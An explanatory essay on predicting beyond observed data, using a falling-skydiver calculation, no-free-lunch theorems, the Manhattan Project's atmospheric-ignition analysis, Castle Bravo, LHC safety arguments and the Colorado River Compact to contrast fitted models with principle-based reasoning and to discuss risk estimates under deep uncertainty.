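# Preparing for conditions never observed by extrapolating from principles or fitting past data

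## Why past data cannot settle what happens in new conditions

Extrapolation is prediction for conditions outside those that the data cover. Engineers extrapolate when they size a dam for a flood larger than any on record, and doctors do it when they prescribe a drug to kinds of patients that the trials left out. Broadly, people can either find a pattern in past data and extend it to the new conditions, or start from general principles, such as physical laws or a known mechanism, and work out what follows from them in those conditions.

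A fitted model bases its predictions mainly on patterns in past data. An insurer's table of accident rates by age is a simple example. A more complex one is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that are set during training to match examples. A principle-based model derives its predictions from stated laws or mechanisms. For example, astronomers predict eclipses by using the law of gravitation and the positions of the sun, earth and moon to calculate where the shadow will fall.

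Few models in use are derived purely from principles or fitted purely to data. Mechanics provides the formula for air resistance on a falling body, but the formula contains a drag coefficient that depends on the body's shape, and NASA obtained typical values for it by measuring models in a wind tunnel. Large simulations contain many such numbers. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical study of when machine-learning models stay reliable, point out that physicists who run complex simulations of particle collisions must tailor these values to each context, which makes the simulations rather like fitted models. Conversely, people who build fitted models choose the variables and the possible shapes of the curve, often using knowledge of the subject. For extrapolation, it matters whether the prediction still depends on the fitted part or the derived part once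 conditions change.

### How conditions can be new

An environment is the conditions in which someone makes a prediction or decision, together with the rules that produce outcomes from those conditions. A distribution shift is the change between the environment where a model learns and the one where people use it. Cases unlike the model's training data are out-of-distribution. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to translate by training on United Nations documents. New UN documents are in-distribution because the same process generates them, but requests from ordinary users are out-of-distribution because they have more colloquial phrasing and different word frequencies.

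The simplest kind of change is when a variable goes outside its recorded range, such as a hotter day or a longer fall than any before. It is also the easiest to detect, because you only need to compare the new value with the old minimum and maximum.

But a case can be new even when every variable is within its recorded range. Suppose every weather station in a dataset is somewhere either hot and dry or cool and wet. A hot, wet place would have a temperature and a rainfall that each appear in the data, but never together. Ecologists meet this problem when they use the climate of a plant's known habitat to predict where else it could grow. In *Here be dragons*, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) built a tool that checks for both out-of-range values and unusual combinations, using a distance measure that accounts for how the variables usually vary together. They tried it on *Acacia cyclops*,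 an Australian shrub that people have introduced widely elsewhere. Of 10,785 points around the world whose climate variables all lay within the recorded ranges, 6,617 (61 per cent) had combinations that did not fit the correlations in the reference data.

A change in how inputs relate to outcomes is harder still to spot, because the inputs themselves look the same. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for estimating loan applicants' risk of default that at first treated different groups fairly. After a few months, more privileged applicants had learned how to game it, and marginalised groups ended up with higher interest rates. The same application details no longer indicated the same risk. They also cite a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using hooks visible at the edges of the images. The hooks were correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, but there is no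 reason to expect the same correlation in another hospital.

### A skydiver after thirty seconds

A skydiver's fall is simple enough to work through in numbers. Suppose that the true speed after *t* seconds, in metres per second, is

v = 55 tanh(9.8t/55)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that rises almost in proportion to its input at first and then flattens out towards 1. The formula comes from two forces. Gravity pulls down with a force mg, the skydiver's mass times 9.8. The air pushes back with a force cv², which grows with the square of the speed. Newton's second law then gives m dv/dt = mg − cv², and the solution, which CSUN's *Falling Object Problem II* (2026), a university mathematics handout, derives step by step, is v = √(mg/c) tanh(√(cg/m) t). At the speed √(mg/c) the drag equals the weight and the skydiver stops accelerating. This is the terminal velocity, here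 55 metres per second, or about 200 kilometres per hour.

Suppose an instrument records the skydiver's speed at 1, 2 and 3 seconds and then fails. The table gives four models' predictions of the speed at 30 seconds. The line and the quadratic are least-squares fits to the three readings, meaning they minimize the sum of squared errors. Both are constrained to start at zero because the skydiver starts from rest.

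| Speed in metres per second | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 9.70 | 18.81 | 26.89 | 55 |
| Straight line, v = 9.14t | 9.14 | 18.28 | 27.42 | 274 |
| Quadratic, v = 10.17t − 0.399t² | 9.77 | 18.74 | 26.91 | −54 |
| Gravity without air resistance, v = 9.8t | 9.80 | 19.60 | 29.40 | 294 |
| Gravity with air resistance | 9.70 | 18.81 | 26.89 | 55 |

The straight line misses each reading by about half a metre per second. It is too low at 1 and 2 seconds and too high at 3, which a careful analyst would take as a sign that the speed is starting to level off. A quadratic can follow that bend and reduces the largest miss to 0.07, but it keeps bending downwards after the last reading. On this curve the skydiver reaches a top speed of about 65 metres per second after 12.7 seconds, stops at 25.5 seconds, and is travelling upwards at 54 metres per second by 30 seconds. The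 quadratic's error at that point is 109 metres per second, half the line's 219, but that is not a reason to prefer it. Adding a cubic term makes the curve pass exactly through all three readings, but it gives a speed of about −1,800 metres per second at 30 seconds.

At 5 seconds, the quadratic gives 40.9, which is closer to the true value of 39.2 than either the line or gravity alone. Such curves often extrapolate well a short way beyond the data, but nothing in a fitted curve shows where it stops being accurate.

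Gravity without air resistance is a true principle that leaves out a force. Its prediction is nearly right at 1 second, when drag is still tiny, but has the largest error of the four at 30 seconds. The error already shows in the record by 3 seconds, when the predicted speed is 2.5 metres per second too high, but someone with only the first reading would have had little reason to doubt the prediction.

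Including drag again gives 55 metres per second. The acceleration has almost stopped by 30 seconds, because the speed reaches 0.99991 of terminal velocity after five "characteristic times", as Nave calculates in *Freefall Velocity with Quadratic Drag*. One characteristic time here is 55/9.8, or 5.6 seconds, so five take 28 seconds. The prediction was bound to succeed because the same formula produced the readings. Someone who knew the form of the law but not the terminal velocity would have to estimate it. The third reading alone is enough to do that well, since an error of 0.1 in the reading changes the estimate by only a little over 1 metre per second. This works because the law relates the slight shortfall from free fall to the terminal velocity. The line and the quadratic are fitted to readings with the same shortfall, but neither includes a terminal velocity to estimate.

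The terminal velocity of 55 metres per second does not hold for a jump from very high altitude. In October 2012 the Austrian skydiver Felix Baumgartner jumped from a balloon at about 39 kilometres, and Colino, Barbero and Tapiador (2014) analysed the GPS data in *Dynamics of a skydiver's epic free fall*. Drag is proportional to air density, and the air at that height is so thin that they could not distinguish the first 20 seconds of the fall from one in a vacuum. He reached the speed of sound after 34 seconds, according to Red Bull, whose project the jump was, and after 50 seconds he was falling at 1,357.6 kilometres per hour, or 377 metres per second. Over the first half-minute, gravity alone is therefore a much better model than a terminal velocity taken from ordinary jumps, which is wrong by a factor of about five. Colino and colleagues also calculated that the drag coefficient was 1.0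 to 1.1 for the slower, belly-down part of the fall and 2.0 to 2.4 around and above the speed of sound, where shock waves form about the body. Newton's second law held throughout, but the figure of 55 depended on air density, posture and the drag coefficient, all of which had changed.

### Why more care with the data does not help

A cleverer analysis of the three readings could not have settled the speed at 30 seconds, because many rules fit those readings exactly. For example, we can add kt(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) to the true formula, where k is any number. The added expression is zero at the start and at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, so the new rule matches the old one on everything observed. At 30 seconds it equals 657,720k, so k = 0.001 raises the predicted speed by 658 metres per second, and other values of k can give any prediction at all. More precise instruments do not help, because the rules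 agree exactly at the recorded times. Further readings eliminate these particular rules, but adding one factor to the expression for each new reading produces more rules that fit all the data. People dismiss such curves because of what they already know about falling bodies from sources other than the three readings.

Russell (1912) describes in *The Problems of Philosophy* a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. If the chicken became more confident of being fed with each meal, it would be most confident on the day it was killed. Each feeding fits the rule that the man feeds chickens, but it fits equally well the rule that he feeds them until they are worth eating. The two rules differ only on the last day, so the earlier feedings cannot show which one is correct.

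Even if the chicken had relied on a principle instead of habit, it would still have depended on past data. In the same chapter, *On Induction*, Russell asks why anyone expects the sun to rise tomorrow. One answer is that it always has. A better one appeals to the laws of motion: the earth is a rotating body, and nothing is about to stop it. But the only reason to believe that those laws will hold tomorrow is that they have held so far. They do have more data behind them, because a sunrise is just one of their countless instances. They also explain apparent exceptions. "Unsupported bodies fall" is false of balloons, but the laws that account for falling stones also account for rising balloons.

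The best general argument for trusting principles in new conditions seems to be that a law that has held for stones, planets and balloons has already worked in many different environments, so relying on it in one more is less risky. This argument doesn't support a principle tested only in a narrow range of conditions, and even the best-tested law gives wrong answers when someone applying it leaves out a force.

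### The no-free-lunch theorem

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates a mathematical version of this problem from computer science. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the mornings before. The three mornings have eight possible histories. A prediction method must fix a guess for each of seven possible pasts (one before the first morning, two before the second and four before the third), so there are 128 possible methods. Across the eight histories, every method makes no mistakes in one, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Its average error is therefore one half, the same as for tossing a coin. This happens because, after any given past, the next bowl is tasty in half of the remaining histories, so either guess is right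 in half of them.

David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that every learning method does equally well on cases outside its data when results are averaged over all possible functions from inputs to outcomes. That average gives every function the same weight, and nearly all of the functions have no pattern in them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, object that this amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible, and that Wolpert has not justified the assumption. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies that he ever advocated the equal weighting and calls it a tool for comparing methods. He argues that a method does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it meets, and that pointing out that the real world is not uniform does not establish which method that is. On either view, no method working from data alone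 can succeed everywhere.

Wolpert's favourite illustration is cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data and keeping whichever method predicts that part best. Over all possible functions, keeping the *worst* performer works just as often, though Wolpert does not suggest doing so. The skydiver example shows that cross-validation has a limit even in an orderly world. If we hold back the third reading and fit the curves to the first two, the quadratic misses the third by 0.45 metres per second and the line by 1.50, so cross-validation selects the quadratic. This is a fair test of prediction one second ahead, but it hardly tests prediction 27 seconds ahead.

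### Inductive bias

When several rules fit the data equally well, something besides the data has to decide between them. A learning method's tendency to prefer some of these rules over others is called its inductive bias, and the word "bias" implies no fault here. Gordon and desJardins quote a 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than strict consistency with the examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe inductive bias by its effects, identifying it with the functions a method tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data.

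Sometimes the user supplies the bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that many standard methods need two inputs, the data and a family of rules to search. Least squares is one of these methods. If the user restricts it to straight lines, it is mathematically guaranteed only to return the best straight line. The user must still judge whether a line was the right thing to look for. "Quadratics that start from zero" and "gravity plus drag" are both biases in this sense, but the second has far more evidence behind it.

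Other biases come with the method. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the simplicity of data by the length of the shortest program that would produce them. Hardly any of the datasets in the no-free-lunch average are simple. The chance that a random string of bits has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself is below one in 500,000. Real datasets can be compressed a great deal, and neural networks favour the same sort of simplicity. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave much higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and even untrained language models with random settings tended to do the same. Networks designed for images could learn from tables of airline delays that the researchers had rearranged into pictures. These findings explain much of why one kind of network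 can learn so many different things, despite what the theorem implies about the average over all functions.

A preference for simplicity explains less about new environments. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish between problems that a learner cannot learn and out-of-distribution cases on which it fails, and in those cases a preference for simplicity can mislead. Of the four skydiver models, the two with the shortest formulas, the line and airless gravity, are the furthest from the truth at 30 seconds. The chicken's rule was also simpler than the correct one.

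Arjovsky concludes that out-of-distribution prediction is impossible without assumptions about the task. Strong assumptions tend to be false of real problems, and weak ones tend not to yield useful predictions. The assumptions that help usually describe what stays the same when conditions change, so when assessing an extrapolation it helps to ask what changed, what didn't, and how anyone could have known this.

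In Baumgartner's jump, the air density changed, and the drag coefficient changed near the speed of sound. Newton's second law and the way drag depends on density stayed the same. A causal model, which describes what produces what, makes explicit which parts change and which stay the same. People could have known most of this beforehand, because the evidence did not depend on anyone having made such a jump. Balloon instruments had measured the air over Albuquerque up to 32 kilometres the day before, and experiments on other bodies had already shown that drag rises around the speed of sound. The chicken might also have foreseen the change in its conditions from what happened to the older birds, though not from its own meals.

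## The first nuclear explosions, where there was no history to fit

Nobody had set off a nuclear explosion before July 1945, so the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had no past explosions to extrapolate from. They did have laboratory measurements of nuclei and a theory of how nuclei react. They used the theory to conclude, correctly, that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 American weapons scientists used the same kind of physics to predict the size of a hydrogen bomb's explosion, and were wrong by a factor of two and a half.

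### Could a bomb ignite the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a bomb could burn the whole atmosphere. At very high temperatures, light nuclei collide hard enough to fuse and release energy. Teller wondered whether a bomb could start this reaction in nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, with each fusion heating more air and causing others. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the train east to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men decided that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, did a calculation instead. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly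 unlikely". He had also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret 1946 report, which Los Alamos National Laboratory later released. The report came a year after Trinity, the first test, but Konopinski had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, and the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

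A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from reactions faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated both rates over a range of temperatures. The gains come from collisions between nitrogen nuclei. Nobody had measured how often these collisions lead to fusion, so the three chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy of one of the most productive outcomes. In one version they also ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart. The losses come mainly from X-rays. At these temperatures, electrons move freely through the air and emit X-rays when nuclei deflect them, and the X-rays escape because the air is transparent to them.

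The three called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It stayed above 1 at every temperature, so the reaction would always die out, but it fell as the temperature rose. Wiescher quotes a lowest value of about 1.6, at just over 10 MeV, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*.

The narrow margin of 1.6 is for air at a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), writing for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, estimated that a bomb heats the surrounding air to around one million degrees. The fireball would also need a radius of at least about 57 metres, because the particles that carry the energy of fusion travel tens of metres through air and would take too much of it out of a smaller region. By the report's figures, heating a sphere of that size to 10 MeV would take roughly a million times the energy of the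 Trinity explosion. In a still larger fireball, X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

The three allowed for a remote chance that the air could burn in a more complicated way that they had not analysed. They also warned that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations.

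Bethe was more confident because, although the explosion was new, the nuclei in the heated air would move with less energy than those physicists routinely studied in laboratories. He therefore had to extrapolate the theory to lower energies, where experiments on light nuclei had always confirmed it, rather than to higher energies, where he expected new phenomena. The main danger was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. He allowed for the strongest resonance possible and still found the result many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

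Bethe also cited evidence from the stars. The elements abundant in air and water are also abundant in stars, at temperatures of up to 20 million degrees, and they would have burned up if they reacted readily there. But physicists knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory, so he treated this as supplementary evidence.

Trinity did not ignite the atmosphere, but this is weak evidence that the calculation was sound, because the test would almost certainly have ended the same way if the true risk had been one in a thousand. Better evidence came in the 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that the rate was lower than Teller and his co-authors had assumed, so their guess was cautious, as they had intended. By then the question had become more pressing, because hydrogen bombs released up to a thousand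 times as much energy as the first atomic bombs.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb was predicted to release about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on how to estimate the risk of very unlikely catastrophes, gives the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the result was nearly double the upper end.

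The designers had said that a reaction involving the isotope lithium-7 would not be important, according to FPRI (2015), an American foreign-policy institute. In fact, it contributed a great deal. The laws of nuclear physics held, but the calculation had left out this reaction's contribution.

The people downwind had no part in the decision. According to DTRA, the US defence agency that published the official history, winds spread radioactive particles over a much larger area than the planners had anticipated. The fallout reached people on distant atolls and ships, some of whom developed acute radiation effects. Some test personnel also received doses well above the operation's limit. One crew member of a Japanese fishing boat died. Within a week the US government was organising a secret medical study of the exposed Marshall Islanders. Rongelap, one of the atolls most damaged by the fallout,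 had no inhabitants in 2021.

The two calculations treated unknowns differently. To show that the air would not burn, Konopinski and his colleagues needed only an upper limit on the energy from fusion, so they could replace every unmeasured quantity with a pessimistic guess. The Bravo designers needed to estimate the actual yield, and their estimate was too low because they treated a doubtful reaction as negligible. The pessimistic method is safer, but it protects only against errors about reactions the physicists have considered. Exaggerating the nitrogen reaction might not have revealed a way for the air to burn that nobody had thought of.

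### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turn this problem into a formula. Suppose a scientific report concludes that the chance of some disaster is one in a billion. That figure is really the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. To get the overall chance, we have to include the possibility that it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

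The vertical bar means "given that". Their example assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The result is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this comes from the second term, so refining the original calculation hardly helps. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Putting 10⁻⁴⁰ into the formula in place of 10⁻⁹ lowers the total by only a tenth of one per cent.

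An argument can be flawed in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to estimate that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, far too young, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of theory, and Castle Bravo as a failure of the model, since the designers understood the physics but applied it too narrowly. As a mistake in calculation they cite the spacecraft that NASA lost at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the calculation is independent of the rest, then

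P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

A second team that independently repeats the arithmetic may catch a confusion of units, but if it uses the same model, it will not find a reaction that the model omits.

### Where the numbers come from

Some evidence supports the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies that imply errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses. A physics report that many experts have checked might be more reliable than either, but it has more places where an error could occur. One influential safety argument for an earlier collider took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have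 a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one.

No comparable evidence supports the estimate for the chance of disaster given a flaw, and the total depends heavily on it. If we keep the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000 but reduce this estimate to one in a million, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is twice the report's estimate instead of a thousand times it. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of disaster given a flaw is the hardest term to estimate.

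One way to make the choice less arbitrary is to consider how large a flaw would have to be to change the conclusion. Bethe's result was many powers of ten below a chain reaction, so an error by a factor of 100 would not have put the atmosphere at risk. Only a process missing from his account could have done so. For Bravo, omitting a single reaction was enough to make the predicted yield wrong, so the same 1 in 1,000 figure should not be applied to both.

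The ignition question also shows how easily people can lose track of what such a number means. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the Trinity test after calculating the odds of catastrophe. Horgan gives the figure in her article as slightly less than one in three million, while Nautilus gives a threshold of three in a million, nine times as high. Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. The formula applies to Bethe's statement too, since a proof of impossibility can also contain a mistake.

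Uncertainty about an argument can also mean that the risk is lower than the report states, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. A more serious worry is that this reasoning could be used to forbid anything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how public bodies assess risk, links this worry to "Pascal's mugging", in which someone uses a tiny chance of an enormous loss to justify any demand. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. That answer works for pencils, but it is less help with a new machine for which someone has proposed a mechanism, even a far-fetched one.

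They also apply the argument to their own method. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the method is wrong and that we should take the one-in-a-billion estimate at face value. The combined figure is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the original. The method can therefore matter even if it is probably wrong, but this calculation still assumes the 10⁻⁶ figure, which depended on the two chosen numbers.

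### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, collides protons at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. Before it started in 2008, some critics feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would consume the earth. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which CERN commissioned, argues against this from theory. Under general relativity, gravity between the particles is far too weak to form a black hole. Some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space do allow one, but Stephen Hawking's work implies that it would evaporate almost immediately. Physicists broadly accepted this effect, called Hawking radiation, although no experiment had directly detected it.

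Besides Hawking radiation, Ellis and colleagues relied on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been producing similar collisions for billions of years. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy needed to match an LHC collision have struck the earth since it formed. Each of the collider's two main detectors was due to record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the earth alone. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives a separate count of 6 × 10²² for the earth, which agrees to within a factor of two.

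But the natural collisions differ from those in the LHC in how fast their products move. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so their products could be slow enough to stay. The speed of the LHC's products is therefore out-of-distribution, however many cosmic rays we count.

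Ellis and colleagues deal with this difference in stages. If black holes did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and matter would slow the charged ones to a stop. Billions of them would then have collected inside the earth and the sun, with no visible effect. A neutral black hole could pass through the earth, but not through a white dwarf or a neutron star, the extremely dense remains of dead stars. If such black holes grew quickly enough to threaten the earth, they would have destroyed these stars long before the stars reached the ages astronomers observe. In versions of the theory where the black holes grow more slowly, the earth would survive for billions of years.

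Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument still applies if the previous one fails. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The arguments about black holes are not completely independent, since they all use physics, and the stellar one needs a model of how black holes absorb matter. But the stellar argument would still hold if black holes did not emit Hawking radiation, which is the most obvious way the theory could fail.

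The natural record also has a weakness. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find themselves on an intact planet even if most planets had been destroyed. An earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), had by then run for five years on a safety case that did not account for this. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it with a model of when planets form, and put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. The earlier argument had given a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year for one type of disaster at RHIC, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a larger danger. The problem affects the white-dwarf evidence less, because people would still be here if black holes had consumed those distant stars.

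Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought that the LHC report should not be the final word. They calculated that, with 6.5 billion lives at stake, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 requires the chance of a flaw times the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such safety case in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They considered it too bold to assume this without a further argument. The stellar evidence makes a much lower figure reasonable for black holes, because we know of no way one could threaten the earth and spare the stars, but we cannot use it to estimate the chance of disaster from mechanisms that nobody has proposed.

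Ellis and colleagues could also use records from earlier machines to assess strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets. Measurements at RHIC matched a model in which particles emerge as if from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, far too hot for most strangelets to hold together. The model implied that the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to produce them. This was still an extrapolation to higher energy, but physicists could check it early because a first test would need only about a thousand collisions between heavy nuclei.

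## Sharing the Colorado River after an unusually wet period

Unlike the Los Alamos physicists, the negotiators who divided the Colorado River in 1922 had a record of past events to extrapolate from. But the record was short and came from an unusually wet period. The river now supplies about 40 million people, and the seven American states that signed the agreement, the Colorado River Compact, are disputing how to share what is left.

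### Eighteen million acre-feet

The Compact splits the states into an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada), and gives each basin the use of 7.5 million acre-feet a year. An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,233 cubic metres. The negotiators relied on an estimated average flow of about 18 million acre-feet a year for 1906 to 1921, according to *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, a news release from the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's main dams. On that estimate, about 3 million acre-feet a year remained after both basins' shares, and in 1944 the United States promised half of it to Mexico.

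Tree rings give a much longer record. Trees in the basin grow wider rings in wet years, so researchers compare ring widths with measured flows for recent decades, then use older rings to estimate earlier flows. This method also relies on a fitted model, and it assumes trees have always responded to moisture in the same way. Stockton and Jacoby published an early reconstruction in 1976, and Woodhouse, Gray and Meko another in *Updated Streamflow Reconstructions for the Upper Colorado River Basin* (2006). The table compares the averages from these reconstructions with the Compact's figure and with gauge averages from two of the bureau's 2026 planning documents, *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* and the *Final Environmental Impact Statement*. The gauge figures are for natural flow, which adds back the water people took out upstream.

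| Period | Basis | Average flow, million acre-feet a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–1921 | Estimate behind the Compact | about 18 |
| Early 1500s–1961 | Tree rings, Stockton and Jacoby | about 13.5 |
| 1490–1997 | Tree rings, Woodhouse and colleagues | 14.3 to 14.7 |
| 1906–2024 | Gauges | 14.6 |
| 1988–2024 | Gauges | 13.0 |
| 2000–2024 | Gauges | 12.4 |
| 2016–2025 | Gauges | 12.1 |

The Compact's figure is 5.6 million acre-feet above the average since 2000, for two reasons. About 3.4 million of the gap is sampling error, the difference between average flow in 1906–1921 and average flow over the whole gauge record. A longer record could have corrected this. Kuhn and Fleck argue in *Science Be Dammed* (2019) that the negotiators could have known better even in 1922, because government hydrologists had evidence of drier years in the late nineteenth century.

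The other 2.2 million is the drop from the long-term average to the average since 2000, and a longer record would not have predicted it. A reconstruction going back to 762 contains no comparable period as dry as 2000 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Resources* (2026). Low winter precipitation has historically been the main cause of drought in the basin, but warming plays a growing part by increasing evaporation and drying the soil, so less of the rain and snow reaches the river. The bureau puts the total shortfall since 2000, relative to twentieth-century conditions, at about 70 million acre-feet. Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the river's two largest reservoirs, together hold about 53 million when full.

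### Is stationarity dead?

Water engineers have traditionally assumed that a river's flow is stationary, meaning that it varies from year to year but stays within what Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) called an "unchanging envelope of variability". If so, the share of past years with low flow is a fair estimate of the chance of low flow in a future year. Their paper, *Stationarity Is Dead*, argued that climate change had altered the averages and extremes of rainfall, evaporation and river flow so much that planners should stop assuming stationarity by default. It proposed using probability models that change over time and draw on climate projections.

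Some hydrologists replied that we can know a river is changing without knowing how. In *Stationarity Is Undead* (2015), Serinaldi and Kilsby point out that a model with a changing average requires estimating more numbers from the same short record, which makes its predictions more uncertain. They argue that a stationary model may still be the better guide unless there is a well-understood reason to expect a particular change. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) add that a stationary process can have wet and dry spells lasting decades, so a run of dry years does not prove that the underlying odds have changed.

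The Colorado's ten-year average was 12.8 million acre-feet for the decade ending in 2023, and the bureau expects about 11.5 million for the decade ending in 2026. A straight line through those two figures reaches zero in the early 2050s. Like the quadratic fitted to the skydiver's first three seconds, this line fits a real change but extends it absurdly far.

Both sides are partly right about the Colorado. The drying has a known mechanism, so it would be reckless to keep using the average flow since 1906. But the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) reports that nobody knows how fast or how far the drying will go, and that scientists do not agree on how to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. Decision researchers call this deep uncertainty.

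### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed Robust Decision Making, a method for choosing a plan without first agreeing on a forecast. Analysts usually predict the future and then find the best plan for it. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe their method as running this analysis backward, starting with a plan and looking for the futures in which it would fail.

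Their main example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California. In 2005 the agency proposed a plan to use 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, without considering climate change. RAND then used a computer model to test the plan in 200 possible futures, which differed in climate, in how well the agency carried out the plan, and in economic and social conditions. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original estimate, and the plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

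The analysts next looked for what the failures had in common. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and they caused high costs only when precipitation fell by at least 10 per cent, the share of it that soaks into aquifers dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

Knowing this, the agency could revise the plan. Checking the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acting when it grew too large, cut the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose to do this and also to expand recycling and the storage of surplus water early, which reduced the failures to 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, even ratepayers who doubted climate change supported the result. These ratepayers only had to agree that the plan should work in a drier future at a reasonable cost, without accepting a climate forecast.

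### The 2012 basin study

The Bureau of Reclamation first used the method on the Colorado in its 2012 *Basin Study*, with RAND's help. Groves, Fischbach and colleagues (2013) describe the work in *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River*. The flow scenarios came from the gauge record, the tree-ring record, a combination of the two, and climate models. The bureau's median estimate was that demand would exceed supply by 3.2 million acre-feet a year by 2060.

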